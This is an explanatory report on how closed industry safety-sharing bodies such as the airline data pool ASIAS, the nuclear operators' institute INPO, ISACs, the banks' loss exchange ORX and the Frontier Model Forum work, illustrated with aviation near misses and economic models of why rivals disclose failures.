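# Members-only information sharing on safety: how closed industry bodies work, and what they offer AI developers

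## What is a members-only safety body?

A members-only safety body, or closed body for short, is an organisation that shares safety information among its members and withholds it from everyone else. The members are usually competitors in a hazardous industry. They tell one another about accidents, malfunctions, near misses and practices that worked, on the understanding that customers, journalists and sometimes regulators won't see the material. US airlines pool flight data, and some drug companies pool the results of animal tests. The operators of US nuclear plants review one another's work through an institute they founded in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Companies trade warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each of which serves one sector. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, agreed in March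 2025 to exchange information about threats to their most capable models and weaknesses in them.

Closed sharing, the exchange of information inside such a body, is one of several routes by which news of a hazard can travel. News of a 1974 near-accident outside Washington traveled part of the way along three of them.

### One near miss, three routes

In October 1974 an airliner bound for Dulles airport received clearance for an approach to runway 12, which the captain took as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. He had read that altitude from the side-view drawing on his chart and overlooked the higher minimum that applied farther out, where the ground rose almost to 1,800 feet. The aircraft landed normally, and the crew worked out afterwards what they had done. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US air accidents, describes the incident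 in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

The crew told their airline, which NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies as United. That January, the airline had set up a programme that let pilots report hazards anonymously and without punishment. It went over the chart with several other pilots, who all read it correctly, and decided it didn't need to change its procedures. It did send its crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. This was closed sharing within a single company, and pilots at other airlines did not get the warning.

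A United representative also contacted Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff at the Dulles tower, and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles from the airport and watch the flights on radar when they had time. United made no formal recommendation to the FAA. On December 1, about six weeks after the near miss, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for the same approach when it was 44 miles out. The crew descended to about 1,800 feet and the plane struck a mountainside, killing all 92 people aboard.

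The public learned of the October flight through the investigation that followed. The NTSB called it "most unfortunate" that the near miss had not led to an inquiry and a wider warning, which "might have" spread United's message in time. The NTSB was right to be cautious, because ignorance was only part of the problem. TWA itself had warned the FAA in 1970 that unclear approach clearances had created a potentially disastrous situation. The FAA circulated an internal notice that December and cancelled it six months later. FAA witnesses testified at the hearing that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase.

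The crash led the FAA to announce a confidential national reporting programme in 1975. It asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. By 1996 NASA had counted more than 338,000 reports and no breaches of a reporter's confidentiality, and it published the lessons in bulletins. Anyone can read what the programme publishes, so it is not a closed body.

### Terms

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The two can overlap. The October flight hurt nobody but went below a published minimum of 3,400 feet, so an official might file it under either heading. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to a failure or that someone could exploit, whether or not this has happened. Dulles had at least two. The chart's side view left out the more distant part of the approach,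 and pilots and controllers understood "cleared for the approach" differently.

De-identification means removing the details that show which person or company a report concerns. Removing names may not be enough, since a rival who knows the date, the airport and the type of aircraft can often guess who the report is about. Many bodies therefore give the records to a trusted third party, a neutral organisation that holds and analyses them so that rivals do not see one another's data. For the airlines' data pool this is MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, told its members that MITRE's position should give "peace of mind" to operators worried about privacy (NBAA, 2017).

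Capture happens when members of a safety body use it to serve their commercial interests at the expense of safety or competition. Manufacturers might use one to agree to stay silent about a defect they all share, or write its entry rules to keep out a new rival. Closed bodies carry this risk because the people who govern them generally work for the companies the bodies are supposed to improve. For instance, utility executives make up the board of the nuclear operators' institute. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a partial remedy in which an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the nuclear industry, advises the board on objectives and methods.

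### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. They differ in timing, direction and purpose. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments, with the aim of learning and preventing incidents. Incident reporting means notifying an authority of an event that meets a set threshold, usually as a legal duty. Reports go one way, from the company to the authority, within a fixed period after the event, and the authority uses them for oversight. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. It happens in real time, mostly inside the affected company, and the direction of communication depends on who can help.

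An authority can receive a report and still leave the hazard in place. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that an Embraer 170 narrowly avoided a military helicopter on 24 May 2013 while circling to land on runway 33 at Washington National airport. The FAA received a mandatory report, its near-collision database listed the event as critical, and control tower staff formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving or closing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. According to NTSB chair Homendy (2026), whose testimony *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* sets out the board's analysis, the FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled no explanation from senior managers. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided in the same area, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

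People disagree about whether near misses should be reported voluntarily or by law. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are better for most of them, and that an overly broad legal duty would flood regulators with unhelpful reports and make companies share less. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, since the duty would fall on them. In slides from a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum adds that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. The 1974 case gives its argument some support, because witnesses told the NTSB that people had hidden unsafe conditions from both the FAA and the airlines for fear of punishment. The case also shows the weakness of relying on voluntary channels, because a crew reported candidly to United's programme, but the lesson was shared only within United.

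### Five design choices

Closed bodies differ in who may join, what members must contribute, who holds the data, what recipients may do with it, and whether the body can press members to act.

A safety body's membership determines whose hazards it learns about. The airlines' pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, began in 2007 with seven airlines and now has agreements with more than 220 operators, including some that fly private aircraft and helicopters. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has only 22 members, but they include every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. That coverage may not last. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The AI developers'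 body, the Frontier Model Forum, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Progress Update* announced a plan to try sharing information with other frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

Members' contributions range from a steady feed of data to whatever they choose to share. Operators in ASIAS supply digital flight records and safety reports from their crews and mechanics. Nuclear operators submit operating data and open their plants to visiting reviewers. Sharing among the AI developers is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits it to three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities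 that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. The Forum argues that this narrow scope brings together the teams that can use the information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how members carry out and use the agreement unclear.

Who holds the data matters most where the raw records would embarrass a company or help its rivals. MITRE keeps the airlines' data in de-identified form, and a board of government and industry representatives must authorise each study before analysts begin. INPO keeps its own store of operating experience, which its *Member Services* describes as the largest in the industry.

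Rules on how members may use shared information keep a safety exchange from becoming a source of commercial intelligence. ASIAS won the airlines' trust by guaranteeing that their data would be used only to advance safety. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. One, "safe development of models", lets a company generate training data to close known safety gaps. This is close to ordinary product work, so outsiders may find it hard to check whether companies are keeping to the limit.

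The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts more pressure on its members than other members-only safety bodies do. INPO says the industry gave it "ample authority to shape industry-wide performance". Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so a poor standing can cost an operator money. This influence would also make capture more damaging, since a body that affects insurance can affect who stays in business.

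ASIAS relies on persuasion and on the powers of other bodies. Its analysts pass findings to a joint government and industry team that adopts safety measures, and to the FAA, which issues alerts. In 2022 their work helped create a new angled approach to one of Denver's parallel runways, which ASIAS calls the culmination of a decade-long effort to reduce the risk of collision there. The Frontier Model Forum reports that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies, but it does not describe these improvements, and its account of the agreement includes no power to require any.

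The table compares the five kinds of body. ISACs and toxicology consortia vary among themselves, so their rows give the usual arrangement.

| Body | Who may join | What members contribute | Who holds the data | What recipients may do | Power to press members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline data pool (ASIAS) | Aircraft operators that sign an agreement | Flight data and staff safety reports | MITRE, in de-identified form | Use it only to advance safety | No direct power; the FAA and a joint team act on findings |
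| Nuclear operators' institute (INPO) | Organisations licensed to build or run US plants; suppliers join some programmes | Operating data and access for reviewers | INPO | Improve their own plants; assessments stay confidential | Strong, through plant reviews and insurers' interest |
| ISAC | Companies in one sector, often for a fee | Threat information, mostly by choice | The center's staff, who can conceal the sender | Defend their systems, within the sender's limits on passing it on | Little or none |
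| Drug-toxicology consortium | Drug companies that sign its agreement | Results of past animal studies, often as the price of access | Usually a neutral host | Predict whether new compounds will be toxic | Little or none |
| AI developers' forum (Frontier Model Forum) | Six companies at present | Voluntary information of three kinds | The Forum runs the channel; little public detail on storage | Nine listed safety and security uses | None described |

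### Candour and concealment

All these bodies rely on secrecy, which can make people candid but can also hide what outsiders need to know. One reason for secrecy is that a company will say less if it expects a fine, a lawsuit or gloating from a competitor. Another is that publishing a working method of attack to warn defenders can also help attackers.

INPO keeps its assessments of plants confidential, so people who live near a plant depend on assessments they cannot check. A former NRC official told Camacho that the commission has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Nieh has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

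Other operators can be outsiders too. After the 2025 collision at Washington, a search of ASIAS found 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, filed between February 2020 and October 2024. The Army did not belong to ASIAS. Homendy testified that helicopter operators in the area were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits, and that one of them changed its procedures once it found out. The airline whose jet was lost was a member, but even it had no access to the radar-based measurements of how close aircraft were coming to one another.

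Secrecy explains at most part of the failure, because the FAA's own air traffic organisation had access to most of these sources and also missed the danger. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the absence of effective data sharing and analysis as one of several contributing factors. One of its recommendations is a public database of close encounters and their locations. The database could use radar tracks and would not need the names of pilots who filed confidential reports.

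## Why would competitors tell one another about their failures?

A company that tells its rivals about a failure risks a lawsuit, an embarrassing leak or the loss of a technical lead, while the rivals get most of the benefit because they can avoid an accident. Whether the company shares what it knows therefore depends largely on what it gets in return.

### Incentives for and against disclosure

One reason to disclose is shared reputation. When one company's accident can reduce public trust in the whole industry or restrict its freedom to operate, each company benefits if its warning prevents an accident at a rival. Nuclear operators have called themselves "hostages of each other", and chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) cites a 2002 report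 in which technology executives worried more about online break-ins damaging trust in e-business than about direct losses.

Companies also share their failures to learn from other members' failures in return. A single company rarely has a serious failure, so it may learn little about the next one from its own records.

Legal risk, however, discourages sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose report that companies feared outsiders could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain what they had told a government agency. They also feared liability for information they had shared in good faith. Companies also worry about leaks. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a federally funded center that collects reports of software flaws. It accused CERT of passing the company's findings to third parties, which it believed included potential competitors.

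Disclosure can also lose a company an advantage over its rivals. If it has paid to find a fix, sharing lets them have it for free. A company may even benefit from a rival's failure. After hackers broke into the online retailer Egghead.com's systems in 2000, customers turned against it, which contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. Other retailers could then win its customers.

Companies can also free-ride, benefiting from others' disclosures while disclosing nothing themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies tell the police about an attack in the hope of punishing the attacker and recovering some of their losses, and tell other companies in the hope that more sharing will improve security. Better security across an industry is a less tangible benefit than recovered money, and it also reaches companies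 that disclose nothing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how far a company's interest can diverge from its industry's. A closed body has n members. An accident causes a loss of L for the member that has it and a loss of sL for every other member, because they share a reputation. One member has learned a lesson and already applied it. If it discloses the lesson, each other member's probability of an accident falls by d.

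Each accident avoided saves the discloser sL, and n−1 other companies might each avoid one, so the discloser's expected gain is (n−1)dsL. The group's expected gain is larger, at (n−1)d(L+(n−1)sL), because each avoided accident saves L for the company that would have had it and sL for each of the others.

Suppose there are six members, an accident costs $1 billion, s is 0.1 and d is 0.01, or one percentage point. A member that discloses a failure gains 5 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $5 million. The group, including that member, gains 5 × 0.01 × $1.5 billion, or $75 million. If disclosure would cost the member $20 million in legal risk and staff time, the member will keep quiet, although disclosure would leave the group $55 million better off.

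A give-to-get rule allows only members who contribute information to receive it, which can make contributing worthwhile for the company. Suppose every member has one lesson to give and the other five contribute theirs. Those five lessons would cut the company's own probability of an accident by five percentage points, which is worth $50 million to it. Without the rule, it would receive them whether or not it contributed, so they would not affect its decision. With the rule, contributing is worth $55 million to the company, well above the $20 million it costs.

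The rule has weaknesses even in this simple setting. Each other contributor is worth $11 million to the company, $10 million for the lesson it supplies and $1 million because its own accident risk falls. Contributing costs $20 million, so the company will join only if at least two others contribute, which makes such a body hard to start. Excluding a company also hurts the members. The outsider's accident risk stays five percentage points higher than it need be, which costs each of them $5 million through shared reputation, so they may prefer to be lenient. A member can also technically comply with the rule by handing over something trivial.

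The incentives change again if a rival's accident helps the discloser, for example by sending it customers. In the formulas, s becomes negative. The table keeps the other numbers the same and leaves out the cost of disclosing.

| Effect of one member's accident on each other member | Discloser's gain without the rule | Group's gain from one lesson | Discloser's gain with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
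| Loses $100 million (s = 0.1) | $5 million | $75 million | $55 million |
| None (s = 0) | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Gains $100 million (s = −0.1) | −$5 million | $25 million | $45 million |

In the last row, the company loses money by warning its rivals, but it might still do so under a give-to-get rule. If s fell to −0.2, the other five companies would together gain exactly what the company that had the accident lost. The industry as a whole would then have no financial interest in preventing the accident, however many people it hurt. None of these sums includes harm to the public.

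### Two models of sharing between rivals

Gordon and colleagues in effect set s to zero. They model two companies that each protect one set of data, such as customer records, and assume that a breach at one has no effect on the other's profits. They acknowledge that a company that profited from its rival's breaches would have a reason to withhold help, but they set that possibility aside to look for less obvious obstacles.

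Each company chooses how much to spend on security, and each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before. When a company shares, a fraction of its spending also protects its partner, without weakening its own protection. Each company minimises the sum of its expected loss and its spending, P(x, θy)L + x, where x is its own spending, y is its partner's spending, θ is the fraction of y that the partner shares, P is the probability of a breach and L is the loss from one. The company stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

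In the simplest version, a dollar of spending shared by a partner replaces a dollar of the company's own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each company would spend $10 million alone and that each shares half of its security work. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives the equivalent of $3.3 million from its partner, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

In other versions of the model, sharing can make security better or worse. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, sharing leads a company to cut its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and the probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.00185 to 0.00194. The company still benefits, because it saves more on security than it loses to the added risk. So a closed body can, in theory, benefit its members without making anyone safer.

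These savings depend on somebody enforcing the agreement. If the companies can choose how much to share before they set their budgets, each does better by sharing less. In the invented example, suppose the first company stops sharing while the second continues. The second must go back to spending $10 million. The first still benefits from half of that, so it needs to spend only $5 million. The second spends $10 million whether it shares or not, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives, voluntary sharing falls to zero.

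Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for the losses other members actually suffer, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. This makes each company care about its partner's breaches as much as its own, which amounts to raising s to 1. If everyone does share fully and spend the right amount, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average. But the body would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each member's risk, and few companies would want to tell it that much. Gordon and colleagues also mention government subsidies, subsidised insurance and regulation, and warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

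Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding competition to the model. Two companies sell similar products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. Customers prefer the company that invests more in security, and they have more confidence in a company that can learn from its rival's disclosures. If news of a company's disclosed breaches leaks out, it loses some customers, some of them to the rival.

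In this model, a company that discloses information gains no customers directly and loses some because of the risk of leaks. It benefits indirectly, because what its rival learns brings the rival more customers. The rival can then raise its price, which lets the discloser charge more too. This effect is strongest where products are most alike, because a price war would hurt those companies most. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore predict more sharing in more competitive industries. They also predict more sharing by larger companies, which spread the benefit of better security over more sales.

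The two models also differ on spending. In the simplest version of the model from Gordon and colleagues, a company spends less on security when its partner shares. In the main version of Gal-Or and Ghose's model, it spends more and also shares more itself, because better security attracts customers. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that companies left to themselves share less than would maximise their joint profits, and that the best level for society is higher still.

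Gal-Or and Ghose's optimism rests partly on their assumptions. They assume that a company's first small disclosure gains more from the rival's higher price than it loses through leaks, which guarantees some sharing. If sharing reduces demand for the rival's product instead, neither company shares anything. If shared information lowers the rival's cost per sale, the rival can undercut the discloser, and the incentive to share weakens. Gal-Or and Ghose say their results then look more like the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues describe.

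The demand effect seems plausible for the companies Gal-Or and Ghose have in mind, including security vendors such as Symantec, whose large corporate customers might notice which suppliers work together. Airline passengers seem less likely to choose a carrier because it belongs to a data pool. Where customers pay no attention to membership, the pessimistic model is probably the better guide, unless the industry has a strong shared reputation. Neither model covers shared reputation properly, because Gordon and colleagues exclude it and, in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a company gains customers when news of a rival's breach leaks.

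In Gal-Or and Ghose's hopeful model, part of the reward for sharing is higher prices, which is awkward for regulators. They find that society still gains overall, but warn that it could lose if members used their meetings to fix prices. They also assume that companies tell the truth about whatever they share.

### A voluntary group: MELANI-net

MELANI-net, the closed user group of Switzerland's national ISAC, offers a partial test of these ideas because its members can choose how much to share. They are senior managers responsible for cybersecurity in government and critical infrastructure companies, and they join only after background checks. A member posts information about a threat on an internal message board, and others comment. Those who want to discuss the details arrange to meet in person.

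For *To share or not to share* (2019), Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues invited all 424 members to take a survey in late 2017, and 262 (62%) replied. After they dropped incomplete answers, their main analysis covered 188 people. They measured how often members shared their own knowledge, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often members commented on what others had shared.

The average score for sharing was 2.68, just below the midpoint. The average for commenting fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of opportunities) and "occasionally" (about 30%). So there was some voluntary sharing, though not a great deal, whereas the model from Gordon and colleagues would lead us to expect none. The true level may be lower, since people who take little part in a group are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

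The table gives the associations from the fullest version of the analysis. The figures in the sharing column are approximate changes on the five-point scale for each one-point rise in the factor. The figures in the commenting column come from a different kind of model, so their sizes cannot be compared with those in the sharing column.

| Factor | Sharing one's own knowledge | Commenting on what others share |
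|---|---|---|
| Expecting help and answers in return | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Expecting better pay or job security | 0.24 | No clear association |
| Finding that sharing takes time and effort | −0.23 | −0.48 |
| Trusting that colleagues' knowledge is useful | 0.30 | No clear association |
| Believing that sharing improves security | No clear association | 0.36 |
| Hoping to gain status in the group | No clear association | No clear association |

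Expecting help in return and finding it laborious to share were the only factors with a clear association in both columns. This fits the idea that people weigh what they will receive against the effort of sharing. The finding on reciprocity is a little fragile, though, because its association with sharing one's own knowledge is statistically significant only when the analysis also allows trust to alter the effect of other factors. Pay and job security mattered less to members who trusted their colleagues' information.

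The survey leaves much of the theory untested. Status in the group is personal and has little to do with an industry's shared reputation. Mermoud and colleagues did not measure fear of lawsuits or of helping a competitor. Their respondents worked in government, banking, energy, health and telecommunications, among other sectors, so many of them were not rivals. The answers are also self-reports from a single period, so they cannot show what caused what. For example, managers who share a lot may expect help because they have already received it.

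Mermoud and colleagues caution against making sharing compulsory based on these results. People forced to share might hand over information that is irrelevant, late or false. Members face the same temptation under a give-to-get rule.

### A group with a rule: the banks' loss-data exchange

ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, has dealt with that temptation by specifying in detail what counts as a contribution. Banks founded it in 2002 to pool records of operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. These losses include fraud and the refunds a bank pays because it lost documents while moving offices.

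The founders had a strong reason to join. *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, described their plans shortly before the launch. Under the coming Basel II rules on bank capital, a bank whose data was good enough for an advanced method of measuring operational risk might hold 25% less capital against that risk. Fred Peemoeller, head of operational risk at Deutsche Bank, said that incomplete and inaccurate data was still a major problem for the larger banks. More than a dozen banks planned to start together, which made it easier to be among the first to contribute. Each would see data only for the types of business on which it had submitted its own history.

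*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011), the rulebook prepared for ORX, leaves members little choice about what they disclose. Under the July 2012 revision, members had to report each quarter every loss of €20,000 or more, across all their banking activities and countries, and resubmit their full history each time. New members could start with the parts of their business where the data was good enough, but ORX expected them to have a plan for reporting the rest. ORX tested each submission before releasing it, and a party independent of the bank's reporting team had to help review the data every year. The rules made exceptions for legal concerns, so fear of lawsuits limited disclosure even under this system. Some of these details may have changed in the current edition, ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (September 2025).

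The same rulebook protected members' identities in several ways:

- Members reported the country where a loss occurred, but ORX grouped countries into regions before sending the data back.
- If a record looked wrong, ORX told the accounting firm PwC, which questioned the bank and relayed its answer.
- ORX accepted historical data from new members and newly acquired businesses only in rounds that included at least four banks, so that nobody could attribute a sudden batch of old losses to one newcomer.
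- A bank that left could not withdraw its records, since the gap would have shown which losses were its own.

These measures probably work better for small losses than for large ones. For any loss of €10 million or more, members also had to state its alleged causes, the legal jurisdiction and the bank's role. Other banks might recognise a very large loss from press reports, whatever ORX removed from the record.

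Banks have kept contributing. After five years the database held 63,554 events from 36 institutions, according to another Risk.net article, *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. It now holds 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in losses, and ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* draws on data from 79 banks. Members can download the data and compare themselves with their peers, as ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* explains. ORX has partly relaxed the give-to-get principle with ORX Lite, a cheaper entry point that includes the full annual report and does not require a firm to exchange loss data.

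It is unclear whether the exchange prevents losses. The 2026 report puts total losses in 2025 at a five-year low, while the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. These figures are little evidence of the effect of sharing without a comparison with similar banks outside ORX.

ORX also had an easier task than a body that collects safety lessons. A loss appears in a bank's accounts, so an auditor can check whether the bank reported it, and everyone can measure it in euros. A near miss may leave no record except in the memory of the people who were there. A rule can require them to report it, but nobody can easily tell when they haven't.

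## How does aviation collect reports of mistakes, and does it act on them?

US aviation has two ways of learning about near misses that might otherwise go unrecorded. People who report their own mistakes get limited protection from punishment, and recorders on the aircraft capture many events that nobody reports. Suppose an airline pilot misreads a chart on the way into an airport, descends 300 feet too low, notices and climbs back. Nobody gets hurt and the passengers never know. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the 2025 collision near Washington, describes how such an error can become known.

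### From the cockpit to the data pool

Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential US programme that NASA runs for the FAA. Specialists first screen each report for urgent hazards and alert the people who can deal with them. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA may therefore know who filed a report until those details are removed.

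A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. The protection covers only the report itself, so the FAA could still act against the pilot if a radar track showed the same descent.

The pilot can also tell the airline, through its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee with members from the airline's management, the pilots' union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. The pilot must have filed promptly and given enough detail for an outsider to assess the problem. The committee rejects reports of deliberate violations or gross negligence, and any that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or intentional falsification. Nobody can use an accepted report as the basis for discipline, and a federal rule protects it from public disclosure. The committee then looks for the underlying problem and a way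 to correct it. Through ASAP the FAA reads reports directly, whereas in 1974 it heard about United's near miss only informally.

Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. A further arrangement matches pilots' and controllers' reports of the same event so that reviewers can compare them. The controllers' union has agreements for this with 35 airlines, but none with the military.

If the pilot doesn't report the mistake, the aircraft's recorder will still show the descent. Many airlines collect and analyse digital data from routine flights, a practice known as Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Analysts can use this data to count how often crews descend too low at that airport, but they need the written report to learn that this pilot misread the chart. Airline safety staff also share experience in person at Infoshare, an invitation-only conference.

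Reports and flight data from many airlines then go into ASIAS, the pool that MITRE holds. According to a 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, airlines remove details that identify the crew and the company before submitting data. The pool now includes hundreds of thousands of safety reports, recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. ASIAS lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 operators of private and on-demand flights and 17 helicopter operators as members, along with manufacturers, flight schools, universities and others.

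A member can compare its safety record with an industry benchmark and ask for an analysis of the combined data. ASIAS does not evaluate individual events, so the pilot's descent would matter only as part of a pattern. The executive board that authorises each study includes the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions.

The board also controls what accident investigators can get. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The board must approve each request, and the NTSB cannot publish what it receives without the board's approval. This reassures the airlines, but it gives the FAA and the industry some control over evidence about their own conduct. During the 2025 investigation, ASIAS gave the NTSB only high-level summaries of the confidential reports.

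### What the results can show

ASIAS analysts have found hazards that others then addressed. One of their first studies looked at an increase in false or overcautious terrain warnings in Northern California. Analysts used the findings to locate other places with many such warnings, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), the joint government and industry group that acts on ASIAS findings, adopted three safety measures. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without a prior accident or incident. In 2018 the FAA issued an alert based on ASIAS data, warning crews at San Francisco that they could run off the end of the runway if they calculated their takeoff with figures for a different runway.

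These cases show that pooled data can lead to warnings and new procedures. It is much harder to say how many accidents they prevented.

The best-known figure is an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation. CAST began work in the late 1990s, aiming to cut fatal accidents by 80% in a decade, and reported this fall in autumn 2007. The data pool started that same autumn, according to the timeline published by ASIAS, so it cannot have caused the fall.

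The older reporting programmes may have contributed, but the trend does not show how much. CAST was also studying past accidents and introducing measures based on them, which could have made flying safer without any confidential reports. Every US airline benefited from changes in air traffic control and equipment, so there is no obvious group of similar airlines without sharing to compare them with. The government set its target after 1996, when two crashes killed 340 people. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that one or two can change the rate sharply, so the decade after an unusually bad year will probably look better whatever anyone does.

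### What the auditors found

Congress has twice told the Department of Transportation's inspector general to examine ASIAS. In the first audit, in 2013, the inspector general found that membership had grown from 11 airlines to 44, which accounted for 95% of US airline operations. Only 24 of the 44 supplied flight-recorder data, which covered about 41% of operations. MITRE considered the sample large enough to reveal trends, but it included no recorder data for some types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year.

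Some of the gaps had mundane causes. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest. Other airlines had older aircraft without suitable equipment. Because the programme was voluntary, the FAA could only ask for better data.

The FAA wanted ASIAS to predict risks before an accident or incident revealed them, and in 2013 it planned improvements through 2018. By the time of the inspector general's second audit, in March 2021, the FAA did not expect full predictive capabilities until 2025. By then, 41 airlines were participating, and they accounted for 99% of operations. But the auditors found that the FAA still had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. According to the ASIAS timeline, work on "enhanced, modernized" capabilities began in 2025, which suggests that the predictive system was late again.

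The auditors also criticised the FAA for keeping confidential data from its own safety inspectors. The FAA said that airlines had never supplied their crews' reports and flight data for use in surveillance. This is a reasonable concern, since an airline might contribute less if it expected inspectors to use the data against it. But many inspectors wanted national trends, which are less sensitive and would help them look for the same problems at the airlines they oversaw.

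The 2013 audit surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts. Of the 475 who replied, only 292 knew anything about ASIAS, and 216 of those (74%) said that access to national trends from confidential reports and flight data would improve oversight. The FAA had said in 2009 that it would open trend data to some headquarters staff the following year, for use in writing guidance for inspectors, but by 2013 it had postponed this until December 2015. In 2021 the auditors found that inspectors still had no access to national trend information. The FAA accepted the auditors' recommendations. National trends need not identify any pilot or airline, so protecting confidentiality does not seem a sufficient reason for more than a decade of delay.

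### Warnings before the 2025 collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a published route, while a PSA Airlines jet circled to land on runway 33 at Reagan National. The maximum altitude on that part of the route was 200 feet. A jet on the normal path to runway 33 might pass only about 75 feet above a helicopter, even if the helicopter stayed below that altitude and over the river's eastern shore. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

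The NTSB set up a group to find out what warnings existed and who could have seen them. Some came from the collision-avoidance system on airliners. This system issues a traffic advisory when another aircraft is close and, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory telling the crew to climb or descend. The table lists the main sources.

| Source | Earlier events near the airport | Who had access |
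|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airline concerned and ASIAS; members could request combined data |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS; the NTSB on request |
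| NASA's ASRS | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| FAA near-collision database | 30 events, including 3 rated critical, 1987 to March 2021 | Anyone, but the FAA stopped updating the public version in 2021 |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Each airline for its own flights, and ASIAS; members could request combined data |
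| FAA system that scans radar for risky encounters (ARIA) | 15,214 encounters within about a mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS; not widely available |
| FAA flight-path system (PDARS) | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA's air traffic organisation |

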